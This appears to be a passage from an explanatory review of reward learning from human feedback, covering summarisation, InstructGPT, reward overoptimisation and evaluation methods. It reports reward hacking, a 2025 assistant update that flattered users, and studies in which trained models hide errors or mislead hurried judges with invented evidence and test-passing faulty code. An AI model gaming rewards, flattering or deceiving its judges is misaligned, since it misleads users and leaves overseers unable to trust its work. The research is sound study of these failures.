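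The model also transferred to news articles without any training on them. On a seven-point scale, its news summaries averaged 5.25, against 5.4 for a model of the same size trained on news summaries and 4.41 for one trained only to imitate Reddit summaries. Its summaries were a little over half as long as the news-trained model's.

These experiments also help explain the 2019 labellers' preferences. On news, the better-trained labellers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary. The researchers looked at the 20 cases where this preference was strongest and mostly agreed with the labellers. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. So the earlier preference for copied news was at least partly sound. On Reddit, copied openings did poorly with the new labellers, while the 2019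 labellers had preferred them to the users' own summaries 97% of the time. The copied openings were a sentence shorter in 2020, but the reversal is large enough to make the shortcut explanation more convincing for Reddit.

### Too much of a good reward

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimise policies against a reward model. They trained several policies against an earlier version of the model, with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

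Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labellers actually liked the summaries less. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. This is overoptimisation, which Ibarz and colleagues also saw when they froze the reward models of their Atari agents.

The worst policy wrote nearly the same summary for every post, though the rough topic of each post was still recognisable. Each summary said that somebody "stubbornly" does something despite a reasonable compromise, and included three question marks, misspelled remarks about negative effects, and a plea ending in "pls halp". Presumably each of these features was weakly associated with better summaries in the comparisons and the policy combined them, but the experiment doesn't establish where they came from.

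The average of the log ratio in the penalty measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. Three policies trained on this reward model with $\lambda$ at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 moved by 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. The final 1.3-billion-parameter summariser moved by 18, and the policy that wrote "pls halp" moved by 250. For a summary of 48 tokens, the maximum length, a distance of 18 makes each token about 1.5 times as likely as under the starting model, and a distance of 250 makes each about 180 times as likely.

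The same procedure produced both the good summariser and the absurd one, and the main difference was how hard the researchers had optimised for the reward model's score. They couldn't tell from that score when to stop, so they had to ask people again.

### Judging a book without reading it

A labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute, but a novel takes many hours. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, dealt with this by cutting the task into bounded pieces:

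1. A program splits the book into passages of about 600 tokens, roughly 200 of them for an average book.
2. The model summarises each passage, with earlier summaries as context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result.
4. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

At every level, labellers compared summaries by judging each one only against the text the model had been given at that step. To compare two summaries of the whole book, a labeller read about a page of lower-level summaries instead of the book itself. Collecting the same judgments from people who had read the book would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

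For the final test, people did read the books. The researchers assigned two labellers to each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, and each labeller wrote their own summary and rated the model's summaries. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got six out of seven for just over 5% of its summaries and five for just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but the model's were much worse on average and often read like a list of events.

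The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single step. Errors from the lower levels add up, and a labeller who sees only the lower-level summaries can't notice them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. He wants a dance, but that is clear only from the rest of the chapter, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. A slow build-up of resentment is even harder to capture. Each sign of it may be too small to appear in any summary, so the final summary can miss what the book is about even when every judgment along the way is reasonable.

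Wu and colleagues also ran a version of the test that was missing in 2020. Using a smaller model on single passages, they found that 5,000 human-written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 summaries, but 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 summaries. Comparisons were also three times as quick to collect. Demonstrations seem to be more useful at the start and comparisons later, which matches what Jeon and colleagues found with a simulated learner.

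### From summaries to any instruction

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's test interface. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. As with the summarisers, training used imitation, a reward model, and reinforcement learning with PPO. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

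Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no less biased on two standard tests, and it got worse at some academic language tasks until the researchers mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training.

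Only 4.2% of the prompts in the comparison data were requests for a summary. Nearly half were requests to write something new, and others were for ideas or conversation. One of the paper's example prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. A contractor can see which list is better written or more sensible, but can't tell whether the advice is good without knowing who is asking and what happens to them afterwards.

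A general assistant's task isn't bounded, because it has no limited setting and a judge often can't recognise success. Under Shah's definition, narrow value learning isn't expected to produce good behaviour in novel circumstances, but a general assistant meets them all the time. InstructGPT handled some of them. It could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although both were rare in its training data. Contractors who had supplied no training data also preferred it at about the same rate as those who had.

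That is real generalisation, but only of instruction-following, and Ouyang and colleagues don't claim more. They describe the model as aligned to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

### When users reward flattery

By 2025 ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, and OpenAI was also learning from their reactions. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

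The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A thumbs-up is more like the approval key in TAMER than a comparison. Users also have a reason to prefer flattery when a reply is about their own work, whereas labellers comparing summaries of a stranger's Reddit post have little. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant, for example, gives the thumbs-up long before finding out whether it is.

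The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, whose ratings, choices between answers and usage suggested that they liked it. Its other evaluations also looked good, but none that could have blocked the release measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the labellers who had trained it, since this shows only that the model has learned to please them.

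The episode isn't a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't shown how much of the flattery the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data caused. But the explanation is plausible, and it comes from a company admitting a mistake.

It also shows how far the training of assistants had moved from a single reward model fitted to comparisons. OpenAI described combining many reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It didn't say how it weighted these signals or which ones relied on human judges. In the final tests, people's choices between answers still helped persuade the company to release the update. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block future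 releases if testers had negative impressions, even when the user tests looked good. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) regarded flattery as an industry-wide problem and doubted that small fixes would get rid of it.

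## Why can a reward model predict human choices well and still train bad behaviour?

Suppose researchers have 100 clips of a simulated robot learning to walk. It walks well in 50, falls over in 49 and slides along on its back in one. The true reward is 1 for walking well and 0 for anything else. A reward model fitted to people's comparisons gives the sliding clip a reward of 5 and every other clip its true reward. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs include the sliding clip, so the model still predicts at least 98% of the choices correctly.

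The robot now trains on this reward, with the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used to keep a language model close to its starting point. As before, the best policy weights each behaviour's starting probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $r$ is the predicted reward, so a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Walks well | Slides | Predicted reward | True reward |
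|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 57% | 8% | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 41% | 45% | 2.63 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% | 4.92 | 0.02 |

Light optimisation makes the robot walk well more often, but harder optimisation makes it slide nearly all the time, even though the predicted reward keeps rising.

The cause is distribution shift, which means that training produces behaviour different from the behaviour researchers used to fit and test the reward model. If a behaviour was rare in the clips, misjudging it barely lowers the model's accuracy, but can still distort training badly if the model greatly overrates it. If the model had given the sliding clip −5 instead of 5, the robot would have slid less.

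More comparisons of the same kind may not solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses overoptimisation in language models as a distribution shift, and concludes that the standard method may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. A reward model that can't fit every example does best on average by fitting common behaviour closely, even if it makes errors on rare behaviour. Optimisation may then lead the policy towards that rare behaviour.

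### Features that merely accompany success

The example did not explain where the error came from. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the sources of such errors in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. They took an agent that already did each task well and replaced some, all or none of its actions with random ones to produce attempts ranging from good to bad. A simulated teacher then compared 52,326 pairs of attempts without making mistakes.

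The table shows how often the reward model predicted the teacher's choices on new pairs, and how often agents succeeded when they trained on the learned reward or on the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training of the agents can't explain these failures. On the reaching task, the reward model gave an average score of 45.0 to the agent trained on it and only 3.4 to the agent trained on the true reward, which did the task much better. The first agent had learned bad behaviour that the reward model rated highly.

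Tien and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion, in which a reward model relies on something that accompanies success without causing it, or combines the right information in the wrong way. In nearly all the feeding clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model therefore learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is negative when the spoon is behind the mouth. If the reward is minus this distance in centimetres, a spoon gets −10 when it is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and +10 when it is 10 cm behind. This rule ranks every approach from the front correctly, but it rates moving the spoon behind the patient's head above feeding the patient.

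On the reaching task, good attempts happened to involve slightly faster joint movements, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. That weight hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the agent learned to fold its arm and spin so fast that the speed term outweighed everything else in the reward.

Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's inputs greatly improved the reaching agent. The same approach didn't help with feeding, because the true reward depends on where the spoon is. Leaving out relevant inputs can also lead to bad behaviour. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time.

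More data helped much more on some tasks than on others. Increasing the training data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% on feeding, but only from 0% to 1% on scratching. The scratching robot improved greatly only after the researchers gave the reward model an extra input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. On HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on running speed, 7,140 pairs were enough that the reward model no longer clearly overrated the agent trained on it. The risk of causal confusion therefore depends on the task and the data, and Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they exhibit it.

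### When a new agent trains on an old reward model

The Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues found loopholes when trained from scratch on frozen reward models. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues examined this kind of failure more systematically. They trained HalfCheetah agents together with reward models, froze the reward models and trained new agents on them. For each setting, they ran the first stage ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward model, for a total of 50 retraining runs.

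Increasing the original agent's practice from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same, made that agent better but made the new agents worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model is trained on too few clips showing how an agent gets from flailing to running. An agent that practises a great deal between questions soon runs well, so most of the clips show good running, and the reward model learns to distinguish that from slightly better running. A new agent needs guidance on the earlier stage from the start, whereas the original agent no longer does.

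Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, found an even sharper contrast when rewards were learned from demonstrations. In their task, a dot has to steer round a wall to a goal. An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Two versions of an adversarial method related to GAIL trained a policy alongside the reward, and those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1. New agents trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

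McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward can't train a new agent has learned a policy rather than a reward function. Someone who only wants a robot that runs in one simulator can keep the policy and discard the reward model. But the failure matters if the reward model is supposed to represent what a person wants, or if researchers hope to train a stronger agent on it later.

Retraining sometimes works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired reward functions by training new agents on them in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The agents performed nearly as well as possible in all three, but in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training continued for much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as in the repair.

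### A law for the rise and fall of true reward

As Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisers harder against a reward model, people's ratings of the summaries rose and then fell. Measuring such a curve precisely takes a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on 90% of these labels, optimised language models against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

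They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the policy from its starting point, they used the KL divergence $K$, the average log ratio described in the last section. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $K = \ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold reward followed

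$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the curve bends downwards. Their values differ between the two methods and change with the size of the proxy and the amount of data.

With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ in the first formula, choosing the best of about 148 answers gives $K \approx 4$ and $d \approx 2$, so the gold reward peaks at $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives $K \approx 10$ and $d \approx 3.16$, and the gold reward falls to about 0.66. About a third of the improvement is lost, even though the chosen answers score higher on the proxy.

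Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it also held at $n = 60{,}000$, so it does more than fit the data they used to choose it.

One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge" and scored it 0.23. Out of 100, it picked a rambling sentence about a tornado and scored it 0.90. The gold model gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Few people would agree with that rating, so the gold model's scores can also differ from human judgment.

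Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy's scores doesn't explain the fall. If true quality and noise both follow bell curves with equal variance, selecting by the proxy yields only half the predicted gain, but true quality still rises with more selection.

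Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward fell less steeply. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model didn't overoptimise more than a smaller one, but the researchers compared only two sizes. Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

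Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one based on a simplified model in which the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve. With $M$ comparisons, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, further optimisation can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises $\ln M$ by only 2.3, which is roughly how much $K$ rises in best-of-$n$ sampling when choosing among ten times as many answers. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

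The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward. A version with $\ln M$ instead of its square root explained 99.0%, and the difference wasn't significant. This is strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

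### Four ways to test a reward model

The easiest test is held-out accuracy, the share of choices a reward model predicts correctly on comparisons it wasn't trained on. It detects a model that has memorised its data or learned nothing. But it can miss errors on behaviour that the test data barely contain, as the robot experiments show. It is also of little use if the labels themselves measure the wrong thing, as with the rules that NotYourRL used in place of human comparisons in Minecraft.

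A reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the language model trained with it much better on some benchmarks than on others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train 17 policies. Accuracy on the benchmark M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' quality, while accuracy on another benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%.

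*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on picking the one correct answer out of four. Scores were a good guide to results with best-of-$n$ sampling but a less complete guide to results with reinforcement learning, where performance could drop considerably if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models. The highest-scoring reward model could therefore be the wrong choice for reinforcement learning.

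Another weakness is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights mistakes by how much harm they would do in training. The weighted score usually predicts the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

Retraining a fresh agent tests the reward model on the behaviour that optimisation produces. It takes more computing, and it can make a good reward model look bad if the training algorithm fails. Researchers can check for this by comparing the reward model's scores for the new agent and for an agent known to be good, as Tien and colleagues did. If the good agent scores higher, at least part of the failure comes from the training algorithm.

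Retraining also tests the learned reward only in the environment where it takes place. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who likes outcome A best, then B, then C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a similar case in a small grid world, where a learned reward closely matched the true one in training but would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal in a new version of the world.

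### Comparing reward functions directly

Gleave and colleagues developed a third test, the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares a learned reward with the true one without training an agent. The comparison has to ignore differences that don't affect the best policy, such as doubling every reward or applying potential shaping. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ gives each state a value, such as its closeness to the goal, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards.

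EPIC first removes the shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $A$, $S$ and $S'$ are a randomly drawn action and two randomly drawn states. If shaping raises $\Phi(s)$ by 1, it lowers the first term by 1. It also lowers the average of $R(s,A,S')$ by 1, and because the formula subtracts that average, the two changes cancel. The other terms similarly cancel changes to $\Phi(s')$ and any constant added to all rewards.

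EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of test transitions, which are single steps from one state to the next. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

so it is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling the rewards makes no difference.

In the task with the dot and the wall, a reward learned from comparisons was at a distance of 0.06 to 0.10 from the true reward, depending on the test transitions. The rewards that had failed at retraining were 0.40 to 0.93 away. Agents trained on the learned reward scored −5.6, close to the −5.2 scored by agents trained on the true reward, and also did well when the researchers moved the wall.

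Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to produce a misleading test result. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it was higher than the reward at the goal. Agents trained on it scored −30.4. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on random movements and almost zero when measured on an expert's movements, because neither policy visited the spot often. A mixture of random and expert movements did reach the spot, and the distance measured on that mixture was 0.40.

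A theorem in the same paper makes this dependence exact. Let regret be the true reward lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. In an environment with finitely many states and actions,

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,c\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. The number $c$ must be large enough that no transition is ever more than $c$ times as common under either of those policies as it is in the test data. If a transition makes up 1% of the data and 98% of what the optimised agent does, $c$ is at least 98. If it never appears in the data, no value of $c$ is large enough and the theorem guarantees nothing. A small error on the test data therefore limits the damage only if the data cover what the agent will end up doing.

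The choice of test data can reverse which of two reward models appears closer to the true reward. On the feeding task, Tien and colleagues fitted one model to perfect labels and another to labels with errors. The model with faulty labels had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward on the attempts used to fit the models (0.136 compared with 0.165), but a larger one on the behaviour that optimisation produced (0.164 compared with 0.130). EPIC also requires a true reward or a trusted substitute, and a task like the backflip has neither.

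The remaining option is for people to judge the agent's final behaviour, which doesn't require a true reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using judgments held back from training, prompts designed to cause failures, safety tests, and checks of how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. But judges see only the situations they are shown, and they can mistake bad behaviour for good, as with the gripper that only appeared to hold an object. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out this gap between the labels and what people intend.

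### How far the remedies help

Collecting fresh comparisons during training addresses the distribution shift most directly. It stopped the endless rallies in Pong, and Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the researchers fit a new reward model in each of $k$ equal rounds, the formula becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about $0.69\,\beta d$, so going from 10 rounds to 20 adds no more than going from 1 to 2. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

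Collecting new labels during training doesn't always fix this problem. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues repeatedly took ten new attempts from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the older attempts, and updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted choices very well, but the agent still performed poorly. Human error can't explain the poor performance, because the teacher was simulated.

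*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a way to get some of the same benefit without new labels. As the policy changes, the method refits the reward model to the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble the policy's current output. If the robot in the opening example slides in 45% of its attempts instead of 1%, comparisons involving sliding should count much more. The paper reports that the policy reached a higher final reward, while ordinary training stagnated. But reweighting can't supply information about behaviour that appears in none of the comparisons.

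An ensemble of reward models helps when its members make different mistakes. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The clips showed little of the outer room, and single reward models sometimes gave places there a very high reward by accident. Some of the new agents trained on single models did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost nothing. With the average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

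Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation in language models, though Eisenstein and colleagues, who ran one of them, concluded that ensembles don't eliminate it. That makes sense, because averaging removes accidental errors but not shared ones. For example, five models trained on clips in which the spoon always comes from the front could all learn to reward the signed distance.

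The last remedy is to limit how far the policy may drift from its starting point. In the opening example, a drift penalty of 2 would have produced a better robot, but a penalty of 0.5 would have produced a useless one. Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. It didn't yield a better policy at any given distance from the starting point, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

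Tien and colleagues tried penalising the reaching robot for drifting from the original attempts, but this made the problem worse. They estimated drift with a separate network, trained in advance to distinguish those attempts from the agent's new behaviour. The agent apparently learned to exploit that network's errors too.

Researchers also have to set a limit at the right level. The rule from Aouad and colleagues suggests how the limit should grow with the number of comparisons, but it doesn't give the exact value for a particular task, so researchers have to find that by checking the agent's behaviour at several stages of training.

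## What do these experiments leave untested about harder value learning?

A person can check an agent's behaviour only if they can tell good behaviour from bad, which is usually easy on bounded tasks. These tasks also provide five other conditions: people's mistakes are small and simple, people agree on what counts as success, their preferences stay the same, somebody has settled the goal in advance, and there are criteria for judging whatever the agent does. Harder value learning lacks some or all of these conditions. Researchers have begun to remove most of them, usually one at a time and often with programs in place of people.

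### A judge who sees only part of what happened

Even a simple task can leave a judge with too little information. In 2017 OpenAI trained a robot to grasp objects, with people judging its attempts from video. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which people preferred because it looked like a grasp. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

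That repair required someone to notice the trick and to know what the video was missing. Both get harder when an agent works out of sight, as a software assistant does when it runs commands and reports back afterwards. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this case mathematically. They assume that the judge sees some evidence $o$, such as a log, and considers which events $s$ might lie behind it. The judge then values the attempt at its average over those possibilities:

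$$G_{\text{apparent}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability the judge gives the events, and $G(s)$ is how good those events really are. The standard method interprets the judge's choices as if the judge had seen everything, so the agent learns to maximise the apparent value.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose half of all installations fail. A working installation is worth 6, a failure with an error message −5, a hidden failure −6, and not attempting an installation 0. The judge knows that an empty log means either a hidden failure or no attempt, and thinks the two equally likely, so the judge values an empty log at −3. Showing errors therefore looks worth $(6-5)/2 = 0.5$ on average, which is correct. Hiding them looks worth $(6-3)/2 = 1.5$, although it is really worth 0. Training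 then teaches the agent to hide errors, unless the judge thinks an empty log has more than a five in six chance of being a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

Making the judge more suspicious can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation logs nothing unless the agent requests a long, detailed log, which the judge would rather not read. If the judge assumes that an empty log means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce the long log every time. The paper calls this overjustification.

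Lang and colleagues proved that, in their model, if the same events always produce the same evidence, a policy that looks best but isn't among the best must inflate its performance, overjustify, or do both, provided that the best policy doesn't also look best.

A learner can sometimes correct for this if it knows exactly what the judge sees and believes, though a real judge's beliefs are much harder to determine. Given that knowledge, the comparisons contain enough information to recover the true values in the example with the long log, but not in the example with hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was ready to hide a failure. In four small tests with a simulated judge, the corrected method found the best policy three times, once by luck according to the paper, while the standard method never did.

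### Real judges in a hurry

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on two tasks and had people judge the output. These people could see all the evidence but had little time to check it. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged output from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which.

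The last two columns of the table show how often people approved wrong output on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong output approved, before | Wrong output approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people judging similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, users comparing chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
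| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models became barely more accurate, if at all, and the programming reward helps explain how. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

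After training, the model's faulty programs could pass every test the students wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs also became harder to read, which made the students rely more on testing. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Rewarding actual correctness instead improved accuracy, and the models misled people far less often.

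Three minutes isn't long enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, let alone check an argument about it. The experiment therefore applies to judges who can't check the work properly, and careful experts with more time might do much better. The programming reward also made the outcome more likely, since it depended only on passing easy tests. But the reading results don't depend on that reward, and one of the reading rewards came from people who judged without a time limit.

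Wen and colleagues could measure the damage only because they already had the right answers. Without them, the rise in approval would have looked like progress. They also tried a kind of detector, based on a model's internal activity, that had worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

### Telling mistakes from preferences

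The choice formula treats mistakes as noise, which was good enough in most Atari games. People's mistakes in larger decisions are more systematic. For example, someone who underestimates how long one project will take tends to underestimate the next one too.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate errors like this from preferences. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the result, $p(R)$. Suppose somebody eats cake every afternoon. Two explanations fit equally well:

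- They like cake, and they choose what they like.
- They dislike cake, and they choose what they dislike.

In general, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as $p$ would treat its opposite. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R)$$

so reversing both the preferences and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Watching for longer doesn't help, and neither does changing the menu, because somebody who always picks what they like least can do so from any menu. This makes the problem worse than the earlier one of the driver who always takes the motorway. If observers can assume that the driver plans well, they can learn more by watching trips in other cities.

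A preference for simple explanations is not enough to rule out the second explanation, perverse as it seems, because it only adds two minus signs to the first. Another useless explanation, that the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do and that they always succeed, is simpler than any realistic one.

A realistic account would have to specify each bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would need to give the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A learner that favours short explanations may therefore prefer the useless ones. The paper proves that the useless explanations are among the shortest, given a reasonable programming language, but only argues informally that realistic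 ones are longer.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour, and propose giving a learner some of them. Earlier methods already did a version of this by specifying a few biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferring them together with the preferences. Asking people what they want also helps, but a learner still has to assume something about how their answers relate to their preferences. Even the order of the questions can change what people say they value.

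So learning values from people may still be possible, but the argument shows that the result depends on assumptions that behaviour can't confirm. On bounded tasks these assumptions are very safe, since nobody seriously suspects that a Breakout player is trying to miss the ball. The short-sighted teacher in *B-Pref* does test a systematic error, but its programmers knew exactly what the error was because they had written it.

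### What averaging hides

Researchers usually told the people who judged robots and summaries what to look for, so their disagreements were mostly about how to apply a shared standard. Users of a real product may want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. One question is whether it should mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States.

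Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit each by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 50 units each. The average benefit is $0.2 \times 50 - 0.8 \times 1 = 9.2$ units. But the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted with the pairwise formula scores it $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ below the alternative. The scores would be the same if every user mildly disliked the information and sometimes chose at random, so they don't show whether a few people badly need it.

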